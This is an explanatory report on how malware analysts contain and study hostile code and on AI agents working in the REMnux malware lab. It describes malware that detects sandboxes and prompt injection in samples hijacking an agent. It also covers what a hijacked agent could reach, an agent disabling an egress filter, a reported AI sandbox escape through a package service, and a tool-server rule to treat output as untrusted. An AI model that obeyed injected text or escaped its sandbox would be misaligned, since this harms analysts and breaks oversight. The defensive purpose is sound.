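# Malware analysis practice and AI agents that review hostile code

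## How malware analysts handle hostile code

Malware is software made to do harm, such as stealing data or holding files for ransom. Malware analysts find out what a particular piece of malware does and how. They work at security companies, banks and government response teams. Because the programs they study could wreck their machines, they have developed standard practices for reading and running malware and recording what happens.

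Security-review agents now do some of the same work. These are AI systems that inspect code for danger or flaws and can call tools or run commands while doing so. Zeltser's *Articles on Malware Analysis* describes software that lets AI agents use more than 200 tools in REMnux, the Linux system for malware analysis that he maintains. An agent with that kind of access may well be able to run the untrusted code it is asked to judge. If it builds a project or runs its tests to understand the code, it takes the same step as a person who double-clicks a suspicious file, but perhaps without considering the decision as that person would.

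Prompt injection is text that someone puts in material an AI reads, such as a comment in a source file, so that the AI treats it as an instruction. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what code running inside it can reach. A sandbox escape occurs when something inside, whether malware or an AI agent working there, gains access to something the sandbox's builders meant to block.

### Identifying the file

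When a company's security team receives a program as an email attachment, for example, the analyst first checks whether anyone has seen it before. A tool computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and the analyst compares it with the hashes of known malware. Other tools report the file type and search for patterns typical of known malware families.

Malware analysts decide how much attention to give each file. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professional analysts at 18 companies for about an hour each. These analysts commonly gave variants of known malware lower priority, and ten moved newer samples up the queue. Fourteen said recognising a variant was still hard.

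At the largest scale, software sorts the files. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, offers a platform named Thorium that takes in more than 10 million files an hour per group of users. It runs static and dynamic tools on the files and pools the results, which can then trigger further analysis.

Even looking a file up can alert the people who wrote it. VirusTotal is a popular service that checks a file against dozens of antivirus engines. In *Building artifact handling and analysis environment*, a training text from the European Union's network security agency, Palkmets, Ciobanu and colleagues (2014) warn that malware authors can watch the service too. If their file turns up there, they know someone has it and is studying it.

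### Reading the program without running it

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. The quickest form is to extract the file's strings, which are runs of readable text such as web addresses, error messages and names of other files. The analyst also lists the program's API calls, which are requests it can make to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection.

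In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) studied 16 reverse engineers, people who work out how a program functions without its source code. All had at least three years' experience. Each recreated a recent job on a shared screen while a researcher asked about every decision. Fifteen of the 16 started from strings and API calls. One malware analyst, looking at code from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), noticed the names of several well-known websites, then calls that open connections, then a check on the result. He had seen malware test for internet access this way before, so he concluded that this program was doing the same.

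Strings and calls only suggest what a program does. To see how it works, the analyst uses a disassembler, which turns the machine code into the processor's elementary instructions, or a decompiler, which reconstructs something closer to the source code a programmer would have written. Reading the result is slow. Votipka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer common malware-analysis questions about decompiled snippets of under 150 lines. Experienced analysts therefore scan for familiar patterns instead of reading everything, form a guess about one function and examine only that function in detail.

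Many malware authors make their programs harder to read by packing them, which means storing the code in scrambled form so that it unscrambles itself only when it runs. A packed file yields few useful strings and no readable code. In interviews by Yong Wong and colleagues, seven analysts dealt with packing by running the sample, and one explained that "it's much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself." Packing therefore gives analysts a reason to run a sample rather than read it, and presumably it would give an agent the same reason.

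### Flaws in the reading tools

Static analysis examines a suspect program without running it, but the analyst's tools still have to process input that an adversary wrote. Each tool contains a parser, the code that interprets a file format, and parsers have bugs. In 2014 the security researcher Michał Zalewski warned people not to run the common tool "strings" on untrusted files, because a malformed file could corrupt the tool's memory. A worse flaw was disclosed in 2021 in ExifTool, which reads the descriptive data stored inside images and documents. An attacker could craft an image that ran commands on the computer of anyone who inspected it with ExifTool (CVE-2021-22204). Both programs are in everyday use, and Portland State University's *Malware Analysis Lab Setup*, the instructions for a 2026 course, lists them among its triage tools, which are used for a first quick look.

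Many security tools use their own code to parse executable files. Where that code differs from the operating system's, a tool can silently misread a program that runs normally. The doctoral thesis *Unveiling and mitigating common pitfalls in malware analysis* (2021) shows that attackers can exploit these parsers on a large, automated scale, and presents evidence that malware authors are increasingly interested in doing so.

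A third problem arises when the tools are on a machine that is already infected. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (July 2013), from the US standards agency NIST, says that malware may have disabled or altered the security tools on its host so that they report nothing wrong. It advises running tools from a protected, verified kit instead, such as one on write-protected removable media.

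Analysts can address the first two problems by reading samples inside the isolated machine as well. Portland State University requires students to do all analysis, including static work, inside the virtual machine and to treat every sample as hostile. A security-review agent has an extra reason to be careful because its language model also interprets the file, which exposes it to prompt injection.

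### Deciding to run it

Sometimes an analyst only needs to read the file. One analyst in the study by Yong Wong and colleagues supplies lists of addresses and files for a firewall to block, and for an ordinary executable he only extracts the strings.

More often, reading the code leaves gaps, which analysts fill with dynamic analysis by running the program and recording what it does. Detonation is the usual word for deliberately running suspected malware in an environment built to contain it. NIST says that examining an infected machine without letting the malware continue running is safer, but that watching the malware run is sometimes much faster and easier.

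Analysts only loosely follow the textbook order of reading a sample's code before running it. Yong Wong and colleagues identified five common workflows, all of which involve dynamic analysis, or running the sample. The largest group, eight analysts, relies mainly on running the sample, sometimes after looking at its strings, and reads the code more deeply if the run shows too little. Three analysts mainly read the code in depth and run a sample only occasionally. The other workflows suit narrower jobs. Three analysts trace attacks that arrive in stages, where one program downloads the next, and four imitate the malware's network protocol to collect information from the attackers' servers.

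Votipka and colleagues found a stronger preference for reading. Their participants mostly used static methods early on, and 13 of the 16 later ran the program under chosen conditions to test a specific guess. But seven also ran it at the start to see how it behaved. That figure may not reflect how malware analysts work, because only five of the 16 did malware analysis as a main task. The rest hunted for vulnerabilities, often in ordinary applications or device firmware, which are much less risky to run early.

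Both studies are small and depend on what people were willing to show or tell. Confidentiality agreements kept some of the analysts from describing company procedures. Still, all 21 malware analysts use virtual machines for dynamic analysis. Professionals differ over when to run a sample, but they agree that it should run in a contained environment. "Read before you run" is therefore a poor summary of how they work, and anyone applying their practice to agents should probably start with containment.

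### The detonation environment

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, called the host. It guards against the most obvious risk, which is that the sample damages the analyst's own computer or spreads from there into the office network. Palkmets and colleagues teach students to build two virtual machines. The sample runs on a Windows machine whose only network connection leads to a Linux machine, which captures all the traffic and controls where it goes. The two are separate because malware can tamper with a filter or recorder that runs on the same machine.

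Malware can also interfere with monitoring tools. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) advises researchers to record malware from a higher privilege level than the malware has, ideally from outside the virtual machine. Some malware alters the core of the operating system and can then control what a sensor at that level records.

Analysts can undo the isolation themselves, for example by sharing folders between the host and the virtual machine, which course slides from the University of the Pacific (2022) forbid. The slides identify human error as the most likely way for malware to get out, as when someone with many windows open launches the sample in the wrong one. They recommend giving the malware machine an ugly desktop background, such as fuchsia, and training yourself to run malware only when you can see that background.

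Analysts also keep a clean snapshot, an image of the virtual machine saved before any infection. No Starch Press' *Building an Anti-evasion Analysis Lab* uses it as the starting point for every detonation. The analyst restores the snapshot after each run so that changes left by one sample aren't mistaken for the behaviour of the next. Restoring it also makes a run repeatable, because a second attempt starts from the same settings. Analysts may take further snapshots partway through so that they don't lose the whole session to a crash in the debugger.

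The analysis machine should hold no real secrets, because malware often collects what it finds and sends it out. Rossow and colleagues ran 10,670 samples from a January 2011 collection and searched the outgoing traffic for details of their own laboratory. In more than a third of the active malware families, at least one sample had sent out the laboratory's internet address, its network hardware address, the Windows user name or the exact Windows version in plain text. The samples are old and these details are harmless, but a working password or access key on the same machine could also have been stolen, and restoring a snapshot does not undo a leak. Palkmets and colleagues likewise list researchers' personal details among what a laboratory must not leak.

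Some malware acts only when it finds something worth attacking, so it may do nothing on an empty machine. Some analysts interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues therefore added documents, user names and a browsing history, or set the language and time zone to match the intended victim's. They did this partly because sandbox-aware malware looks for signs of analysis and hides or changes its behaviour when it finds them. When a sample resisted analysis, four analysts reran it on a physical computer.

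### The network question

Network access causes the sharpest conflict between containing malware and getting good results. An outbound path is any connection through which something inside a sandbox can reach systems outside it. If an outbound path is open, a sample can send spam, infect other people's computers or join an attack on a website. It can also contact its authors, which reveals that somebody is running their program. Palkmets and colleagues recommend keeping a laboratory offline by default, with the option of going online.

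Much malware does little when offline because it waits for commands from a server or downloads its harmful part only after connecting. Laboratories therefore use a network simulator, a program that responds as the internet's web, mail and name servers would. The sample then runs far enough to show what it tries to contact and how. The method also works when the attackers' real server has gone offline. However, simulators work on only some malware. Rossow and colleagues saw spam programs stop running when the laboratory redirected their messages to a local server that accepted all of them.

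For that reason, many professionals let malware connect to the internet, with some restrictions. Seventeen of the 21 analysts interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues thought it useful to observe a sample with real internet access. They take precautions such as blocking the protocols that malware uses for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. But two analysts from incident response and threat intelligence teams worried that attackers would trace the connection back to their company, even if it was routed through another location.

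Rossow and colleagues favor giving malware network access if researchers enforce and describe a containment policy, since they argue that access makes experiments much more realistic. In their own experiments, they redirected spam and infection attempts to decoy machines, capped bandwidth and the number of simultaneous connections, and used an intrusion detector to monitor for breaches. They allowed the kinds of traffic that malware uses to receive orders. This is a compromise, since an order can itself be harmful and stolen data can travel over a permitted protocol. An allowlist is stricter because it blocks every destination or action that isn't explicitly permitted.

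Fifteen of the 21 analysts ran samples for less than five minutes, mainly because computing resources were scarce. One also pointed out that a short run limits the damage. Malware that delays its activity may reveal nothing in such a short run, and four analysts preferred runs of several hours.

The best evidence on how consistently people apply these precautions is old and comes from academia. Rossow and colleagues reviewed 36 research papers from 2006 to 2011 whose experiments ran malware. Containment was relevant to 28 of them. Of those, 71% did not mention it, and two papers stated that the researchers had deliberately not used containment. Papers at the leading conferences were not much better. These omissions don't prove that the researchers were careless in the laboratory, since they may have left the details to technical reports, though few of the reports the reviewers checked contained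 them. At the least, experts often did not think containment worth mentioning in their papers, and their readers could not check it.

Even a careful builder can set up a malware sandbox incorrectly. In *SoK*, a guide to these sandboxes, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues describe them as complex enough to overwhelm newcomers and warn that using them incorrectly can harm the security applications that depend on them.

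### Watching the run and writing it up

Once the environment is ready, the analyst starts the recording tools and then runs the sample. The tools usually record which processes the sample starts, which files and system settings it changes, and what it sends over the network. One analyst told Yong Wong and colleagues that he always runs two process monitors and a traffic recorder, and compares the state of the machine before and after running the sample.

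Interpreting the records takes practice, because an uninfected Windows computer also produces a lot of activity. Another analyst in the study said that you need to know what normal behaviour looks like before a sandbox is useful, and that people make mistakes when they don't.

Analysts also run a program more deliberately, to answer a question that came up while reading its code. Twelve of the 16 people observed by Votipka and colleagues used a debugger, a tool that can pause a program at any point and show the contents of its memory. Five altered the program to make it follow a particular execution path. One analyst suspected that a piece of malware used a known encryption method, Blowfish. He downloaded a public version of Blowfish, ran both programs on a file of zeros and compared the outputs to see whether the malware's author had modified the method. Analysts use results like this as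 they continue reading, which raises new questions, and they repeat the process until they have answered the original question.

Analysts finish by writing a report. Its most immediately useful contents are indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file hashes, internet addresses and changed settings that other people can use to search their own systems for the same malware. Descriptions of behaviour stay useful longer than hashes, since an attacker can change a file's hash by altering a single byte. In *Malware Analysis Report Template*, Zeltser asks analysts to document the role of each file when an attack uses several, such as installing another program. The template puts findings that defenders can act on first and the supporting analysis after them, so readers can check how the analyst reached a conclusion.

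That only works if the analyst kept notes along the way. In SANS's *How to Track Your Malware Analysis Findings*, an analyst at the security training organisation gives a personal rule: "if you don't document it, it didn't happen." The experienced reverse engineers interviewed in *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) had trouble keeping track of hypotheses, organising results and reporting them. Intense time pressure and working conditions make this harder, as the engineers often work on isolated networks where sharing a file with a colleague is awkward.

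## Malware that detects a sandbox

Malware that runs in an analyst's laboratory reaches no victims and gives defenders addresses to block and behaviour to search for, so its author benefits if it conceals its purpose there. *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) describes malicious programs that respond to a sandbox by crashing, doing nothing harmful or posing as a legitimate application.

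*Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion*, an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, divides the checks that malware uses to detect a sandbox into three types. System checks look for features of the machine that suggest a virtual machine or sandbox. User activity checks look for evidence that a person uses the computer. Time-based checks use the clock, and can for example look for signs that a sandbox is making time appear to pass faster so that delayed behaviour shows up sooner. If the checks suggest a sandbox, the malware may shut down or hide its main functions. It may also not install a second program that it would otherwise have installed, so the analyst sees some real activity but misses the harmful part.

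A program can also be inactive in a sandbox without having detected it. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) describes Blackmoon, a family of banking malware that tries to insert its code into particular other programs and exits if none of them is running. None was running in the researchers' sandbox. Other files failed because a component or start-up option they needed was missing. Before analysing their results, the researchers discarded every file that had shown too little activity, about a tenth of both the malicious and the benign files. The benign files presumably weren't trying to evade analysis, so inactivity often has an ordinary cause. An analyst can't easily tell the cause from the recording alone.

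### How common evasion is

*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest measurements. The researchers collected 183,340 Windows programs and ran each for five minutes under a tool that recognises 53 known techniques for evading dynamic analysis. To keep samples running, the tool also gave false answers to checks that would have exposed it. A sample that quit after detecting the tool would not have revealed its remaining checks.

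Among malware first seen in 2016, 32% of the samples that started used at least one evasion technique. The share was 30% for 2018, 40% for 2020, and 42% in a separate collection of fresh samples from 697 malware families. Among benign programs, it was 8%. Most evasive samples used only one or two techniques. About two-thirds of the families had at least one evasive sample, but only 33 families used evasion in every sample, so an analyst who recognises the family often still doesn't know whether a given sample will use evasion.

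In this study, malware from groups that run long, targeted campaigns used evasion techniques slightly less often (30%) than ordinary malware. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that also found that targeted malware did not generally use these techniques more.

Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware*, looked for 92 evasion techniques in 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019. They report that evasion became slightly more prevalent over the decade, by 12%, while the techniques used changed much more. The results suggest that malware authors replace old checks as defenders learn to defeat them.

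Earlier estimates collected by Maffia and colleagues range from 0.03% to 81.4%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The lowest figure comes from a 2009 study of 901,294 files, which counted only techniques aimed at the researchers' own sandbox. About 400 times as many of the same files (12.45%) stopped without showing enough activity, which is a possible sign of evasion. The highest figure comes from a 2012 study and is the share of 883 samples that used any technique against virtual machines.

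A third approach is to compare how malware behaves with and without observation. A 2008 study did this for 6,900 malicious programs and found that 40% did less harm when observed. But 39% did less harm under a debugger and only 4% did in a virtual machine, so quoting 40% as the rate of sandbox evasion overstates it about tenfold.

Researchers also have to decide which checks count as evasion, since many have innocent uses. Maffia and colleagues tested the most common ones by running samples twice, once with the tool's false answer and once without. For the four most frequent checks, the samples behaved the same way in about 92% of cases, and the researchers left these four out of their totals. The most frequent one appeared in more than 55% of the samples in every collection, so including it would have raised every published rate above one half, even the rate for benign software. *Comparing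 Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 figure of 98% for malware with at least one evasive technique, and its own definition of evasion is broader, including disguising code to make it harder to read.

An analyst most needs to know the chance that a malicious file will show no malicious behavior in a particular sandbox, and none of these numbers measures it. The prevalence studies mostly count attempts to detect a sandbox, and whether an attempt succeeds depends on how well the sandbox is built.

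### How long to watch

The simplest way to evade a sandbox is to wait until the run ends. To measure how much this matters, Küchler and colleagues ran about 86,000 malicious and 14,000 benign files for up to 15 minutes each and recorded which pieces of each program's code ran and when. Among files that ran properly, 98% of the code that ran at all had done so within two minutes. Programs kept making requests to the operating system after that, but mostly from code that had already run, as when ransomware encrypts one file after another. A classifier trained to separate malicious from benign files did no better with ten minutes of data than with two.

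To learn what companies do, the researchers submitted a harmless program that reported back to them while it ran. It reached 32 sandboxes, which typically ran it for 30 seconds to four minutes. Only four skipped the pauses a program requests. In the main experiment, 2% to 3% of the malicious samples paused long enough to outlast a typical sandbox that doesn't skip pauses.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar answer in *The rhythm of execution*, which modelled how quickly a sandbox stops producing new information about a sample. According to the publisher's summary, HEP Journals' *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection* (2026), they analysed 111,747 malware samples and obtained more than 90% of the useful information in the first three minutes. After that, the probability of seeing anything new was 9.2%, and after ten minutes it was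 5.6%. They recommend runs of three to five minutes.

These results support the short runs that most professional analysts already use, at least for malware that acts during the run. They provide much less evidence about a file that has done nothing. The 98% is a share of the code that ran within 15 minutes in one sandbox, so it excludes any code that a sample held back for the whole period. A single run typically executed only 10% to 40% of a program's code. Benign programs averaged 24%, so a large unexecuted remainder isn't suspicious in itself, but the run gives no information about that code.

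The right run length also depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that ran samples for up to an hour. The first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network addresses the samples eventually contacted, so someone compiling a list of addresses to block would want the longer run.

### Sandboxes that look unused

Analysts restore a sandbox to a clean snapshot after every detonation, so it never accumulates a history of use. Miramirkhani and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise a sandbox by this lack of history. They measured general signs of wear on 270 computers in real use and on sandboxes from 16 vendors. They trained a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, using half of the sandbox data and tested it on the other half. The tree distinguished real machines from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy.

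The method doesn't depend on finding a virtual machine or a monitoring tool, so moving the analysis to a physical computer doesn't help if that computer is also freshly installed. The operator also can't just fill in plausible values, because the signs of wear are related to one another and to the apparent age of the system. The researchers offer statistical models for ageing a sandbox consistently. Their experiment shows that the detection method would work, but they did not measure how much real malware uses it.

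AI software has created a new difference between sandboxes and real computers. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, compared seven sandboxes with three reference machines on which people had installed AI software. Twelve traces of such software appeared on the reference machines and in none of the sandboxes. The researchers then installed AI tools on a clean computer in 214 steps. The share of their checks that found something rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the results of older tests for virtual machines hardly changed. When the traces were faked superficially, a slightly more careful check exposed them. To imitate a real computer convincingly, a sandbox operator would have to install working AI software and keep it up to date.

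Three reference machines are very few, and malware that ran only on machines with AI software would also miss every potential victim who has none. Such a check would make most sense against software developers, 62% of whom use an AI coding assistant, according to an industry survey that Sui and colleagues cite. Checks for virtual machines became less common between 2016 and 2020, possibly for a similar reason. Maffia and colleagues suggest that so many companies now run their servers on virtual machines that malware avoiding them would miss valuable targets.

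### How analysts respond

Only two of the 24 expert analysts whom Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed for the 2024 study named sandbox evasion as the most challenging kind of evasion, while nine named obfuscated code. One of the analysts interviewed explained that a sample that resists the sandbox can be run on a real system with many of the same monitoring tools.

Sixteen of the 24 change the environment when a sample hides its behavior. Some alter their existing sandbox, and nine move the sample to a more resistant commercial or in-house sandbox or to a physical machine. Builders can make a sandbox more resistant in two broad ways. They can remove the traces that reveal it, for instance by monitoring from outside the virtual machine, although this makes the program's behavior harder to interpret. Or they can leave the traces in place and return false answers when a program checks for them,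 as Maffia and colleagues did. One analyst's team adds a countermeasure to its in-house sandbox whenever it finds a new check. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* describes an attempt to automate that work with a language model that analyzes how a sample evaded the sandbox and refines the countermeasures after each run.

Physical machines have no traces of virtualisation for malware to detect. But they are harder to monitor and process fewer samples, so laboratories tend to save them for cases that justify the effort.

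Analysts can also run the same sample in several environments and compare the results. If a program contacts a server from a physical computer but exits at once in a virtual machine, the difference is evidence even before anyone knows what caused it. The comparison fails when every environment has the same giveaway, such as no signs of past use, or when the sample acts only on a target that none of them contains.

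When changing the environment doesn't help, or takes too long, analysts go back to the code. Fifteen of the experts described roughly the same routine. They run the sample until it stops to find out which part of the disassembled code to read. From the instructions there, they work out what result the check must return for the program to continue. Then they use a debugger to supply that result, or edit the program to remove the check, and run it to the next one. This is tedious when a sample contains many checks, so five analysts sometimes run only the function they care about, after setting up its inputs by hand.

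### What a quiet run is worth

A worked example shows how far a quiet run should change an analyst's mind. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the studies. Suppose that 10% of the files arriving at a laboratory are malicious. In its sandbox, 40% of the malicious files and 98% of the benign files stay quiet, meaning that they do nothing suspicious. For 1,000 files, the results are:

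| | Stay quiet | Act suspiciously | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Benign | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| All files | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

Of the 922 quiet files, 40 are malicious. The probability that a quiet file is malicious is therefore

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.040}{0.922} \approx 4.3\%.$$

The quiet run lowers the probability that a file is malicious from 10% to about 4.3%, or roughly one in 23. Suspicious behaviour is much stronger evidence, since 60 of the 78 files that showed it (77%) are malicious.

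The chance that a quiet file is malicious depends heavily on both the analyst's initial estimate and the sandbox. If the file came to the laboratory because something already looked wrong, and the analyst put the chance of malice at 50%, a quiet run would lower it only to 29%. If the initial estimate were 10% and the sandbox were so realistic that only 10% of malicious files stayed quiet, a quiet run would lower the chance to 1.1%. Few analysts know what share of malicious files stay quiet in their own sandbox, and that share changes as malware authors learn new checks.

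Repeated runs in the same sandbox are far from independent. The operator restores the same snapshot each time, so a program that checks its surroundings gets the same results and behaves the same way. If all 40 quiet malicious files and all 882 quiet benign ones stay quiet again, the probability that a quiet file is malicious remains 4.3% however many times the analyst repeats the run. If the second run were independent of the first, with the same rates, two quiet runs would lower that probability from 10% to 1.8%. A repeat can still catch a program that acts at random or on a certain date, or one whose server was briefly offline.

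Running the files in a different environment can expose more of the malicious ones. If half of the 40 hidden files showed malicious behavior on a well-used physical machine, and none of the benign files did, the probability that a remaining file is malicious would fall to 2.2%.

For a security-review agent, this means that a run in which nothing happens is weak evidence that code is safe. A newly created container with no user and little or no network access is much like the environments that malware already recognises. The measured rates may not apply exactly, since nearly all of them are for Windows programs and an agent may be reviewing a software package for another system, but the reasoning doesn't depend on Windows. An agent that reruns the code five times in identical containers learns little more than it did from the first run.

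The agent's report should state the conditions of the run, because "no malicious behaviour found" leaves the reader to guess at them. A more useful report would say that the program ran for three minutes in a fresh virtual machine without internet access, opened no connections, changed no files outside its own folder, and never ran its function for downloading updates. The reader could then decide whether to repeat the test with a network connection or read the update function.

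## AI agents in the REMnux malware laboratory

Analysts can already give an AI agent a malware laboratory to work in. REMnux is a free Linux toolkit that Lenny Zeltser first released in 2010 for teaching malware analysis. Analysts run it as a virtual machine or as a container, a lighter form of isolation that shares the core of the host's operating system. In *REMnux v8*, Zeltser calls support for AI agents the most notable change in the eighth major release, which came out in 2026.

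An agent with only a command line could run the same tools, but it would have to choose the right one for each task, recall its options and interpret the raw output. The new release adds an MCP server (called the tool server below), a program that helps with all three. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI assistants use outside tools.

### From the analyst's question to the sample

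Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* divides the work among the analyst, the agent, the tool server and REMnux itself, where the sample is stored. When an analyst asks what a suspicious program does, the request travels like this:

1. The agent's software sends the question to a language model, which usually runs on another company's computers.
2. The model picks a tool request, such as one to analyse the file.
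3. The tool server turns the request into commands and runs them on REMnux.
4. The tool server collects the output and returns it to the agent as text.
5. The agent's software passes that text to the model, which picks the next request or answers the analyst.

Some requests leave more decisions to the agent than others. One runs tools suited to the file's type, about 16 for a Windows program at the standard setting. Another only lists recommended tools, so the analyst can review the plan before anything runs. A third runs any command the agent writes, which could in principle include launching a Linux sample.

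The tool server also supplies some of the knowledge of an experienced analyst. Many analysis tools exit with what looks like an error code when they find something, and the server interprets these codes correctly. When a tool flags the Windows function GetProcAddress, the server adds a reminder that most Windows programs use it. Zeltser built in this neutral wording because agents tend to label everything suspicious. If the combined output is longer than about 32 kilobytes, the server gives the agent a summary and saves the full output to a file. The agent may then draw its conclusions from the summary unless someone has it open the file.

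In the abstract of a September conference talk, Zeltser (2026) reports full investigations of real samples by an AI agent in about ten minutes, with 25 to 30 tool calls and no human review at each step. In Zeltser's *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer*, the agent worked largely on its own for about eight minutes and rebuilt a hidden program from fragments scattered across several files. These are the developer's own examples, and they don't show how often such an investigation goes wrong.

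### What leaves the laboratory

In the recommended set-up, the sample stays on REMnux and only text goes to the company that runs the model. That text includes strings from the sample, network addresses, tool output and the agent's summaries. Malware can contain information about its victims, so Zeltser advises analysts to choose a provider whose data handling they trust. REMnux's maintainers say that data sent to the model preconfigured in REMnux's AI assistant may be used for training, and they recommend a different model for real work.

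Sending only text to the provider can still send the sample, because some malware is a script and an agent that reads the script sends the program itself. The tool server can also move files. *AI-Assisted Security Analysis*, a Portland State University course page, lists a request that copies a file from REMnux's output folder to the analyst's own computer in a password-protected archive. The university separately tells students never to use a workflow that would send a sample, or a decoded part of one, to an outside service, but the tool server doesn't appear to enforce this rule.

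In Zeltser's *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer*, the agent downloaded the sample directly from a server the attackers controlled. This was convenient, but it required outbound network access to their server, and such a download could alert them that somebody had found their file.

### Where the agent runs

The published setups differ mainly in where the agent and the tool server run. The last column of the table applies to the worst case, in which text inside a sample has taken control of the agent.

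| Set-up | Does REMnux need the internet? | What a hijacked agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and tool server on REMnux, remote model | Yes, to reach the model | REMnux, the laboratory network and any internet destination the operator permits |
| Agent and tool server on the analyst's workstation | No | The workstation's files and network, and REMnux |
| Agent on the workstation, tool server on REMnux | No | The workstation's files and network, and REMnux |
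| Agent, tool server and model all on REMnux | No | REMnux and the laboratory network |

Running the model locally removes the need for an internet connection, but few analysts have hardware that can run a capable model. Most therefore have to choose between the other arrangements, and the published advice conflicts. Zeltser's *Designing a Malware Analysis Lab With REMnux* (2026) describes running the agent on the workstation as the higher-risk choice, because a hijacked agent would act on the analyst's own computer instead of in a disposable virtual machine. For local laboratories, Portland State University's *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code* recommends running the tool server on the workstation and REMnux in a container beside it.

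The workstation set-up has the advantage that the machine holding the malware can stay offline. But the agent then reads an attacker's text on the machine that holds the analyst's private files. The tool server's default settings increase the risk. A tool server on the workstation can read and write wherever the user's account can, according to its installation instructions as reproduced by Glama, a directory of such servers. Two optional settings confine it to one folder.

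The container may not be offline either. Containers have internet access through the host by default, and the start command in the university's instructions leaves it on, so an operator has to turn it off.

Zeltser's preference for running the agent on a disposable machine seems right for hostile samples, because the agent is the component most exposed to the attacker's text. Analysts who want the agent on their workstation can reduce the risk by running it in a sandbox that limits which files it reads and which servers it contacts, as Zeltser also suggests.

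### Two machines and one outbound path

Zeltser's laboratory follows the two-machine layout that Palkmets and colleagues taught in 2014. Windows samples run on one virtual machine, and REMnux runs on the other to receive their traffic. The agent runs on REMnux and can use the private network between them to copy files to the Windows machine or control a debugger there.

A disassembler works offline, but an agent relies on its model to choose every step, so an investigation that uses a remote model stops if the connection is lost. Zeltser therefore gives REMnux a second network adapter that connects to the internet. The machine that receives the malware's traffic can then also reach the internet, which analysts normally try to avoid.

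REMnux includes a script called restrict-egress that blocks outgoing connections except to destinations the operator lists, such as the model provider's domain. If the agent follows instructions in a sample to fetch a program from an attacker's server, the connection fails. The allowlist also keeps the agent from downloading extra tools without approval. With only the model provider on the list, the agent in the Chrome example could not have downloaded its sample.

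This protection has several limits. The script is off until somebody configures it, and the operator has to switch it off to update REMnux. It controls where data goes but not what the data contains, so anything the agent includes in a message to its model still leaves the laboratory. A permitted service can also provide a way out, as a package service did in the OpenAI sandbox escape of July 2026.

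The filter also runs on the machine it restricts, where anyone with administrator rights can disable it. A filter on a separate machine would be harder for a hijacked agent to disable.

In Zeltser's design, Windows samples run on a separate machine, but Linux samples can run on REMnux, which also has the agent's internet connection and its credentials, such as the key to its account with the model provider. Analysts normally keep real secrets off a machine that runs malware. Putting the agent on a third system, which Zeltser mentions as a less common option, would separate the malware from the agent's credentials and internet connection.

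### Warnings about text in samples

REMnux's maintainers warn that malware samples can carry prompt injections, which a later section covers. The tool server has some safeguards, but the maintainers name isolation and the analyst's judgment as the primary defences. They say there is a small chance that malicious output will influence the agent when the tool server runs on the workstation, but they don't give a figure. The chance presumably depends on how many malware authors try prompt injection.

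As one safeguard, the tool server instructs each agent that connects to treat all tool output as untrusted. Portland State University calls measures like this "mitigations, not guarantees", which is fair, since the instruction works only if the model follows it over any instructions in the sample. The university tells students to read the raw output as well as the agent's summary, to confirm important verdicts with at least two independent tools, and to treat odd behaviour by the agent as a possible sign of prompt injection.

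Its other page goes further and describes the raw output as ground truth. That is too strong, since the tools can also misread a malformed file, but raw output is still better evidence than a summary of it.

### G DATA's trial

*Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis*, published in March 2026 by the German antivirus company G DATA, describes an independent test of a similar laboratory. The analyst who wrote it had 11 years in the field, disliked AI-written malware reports and had avoided using AI. That changed after the analyst spent half an hour getting partway into a sample, and a near-beginner then used AI to produce a script that unpacked every stage of it.

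The trial used two virtual machines on a 12-year-old laptop. The agent ran on REMnux, which was meant for static analysis and had an internet connection so the agent could reach the model. A Windows 10 machine, connected only to an internal network, was for running malicious code. The agent could remotely operate that machine's command line and a debugger. The write-up doesn't mention an allowlist on the REMnux connection.

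The analyst first tried OpenAI's GPT 5.1, its cheaper mini version and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an easy sample, an Office document that exploits a flaw in Microsoft's equation editor. The exploit runs a small piece of code that downloads the next part of the attack. The models had to recognise the exploit and find the download address.

- The mini model called the document clean because it contained no macros, the small programs that Office files often carry. It also reported a suspicious domain, which was really the website of the analysis tool it had just used. The tool prints that address at the top of its output.
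- GPT 5.1 noticed that the file was unusual but found nothing malicious until the analyst told it to look for the equation editor exploit. It then located the code, ran it in an emulator (a program that imitates a computer) and obtained the address. It later made the same mistake about the tool's website.
- Sonnet 4.6 identified the likely exploit and reached the right verdict without help. It failed to find the address by searching the extracted files, because the code assembles the address only as it runs. Once the analyst suggested emulation, it succeeded immediately.

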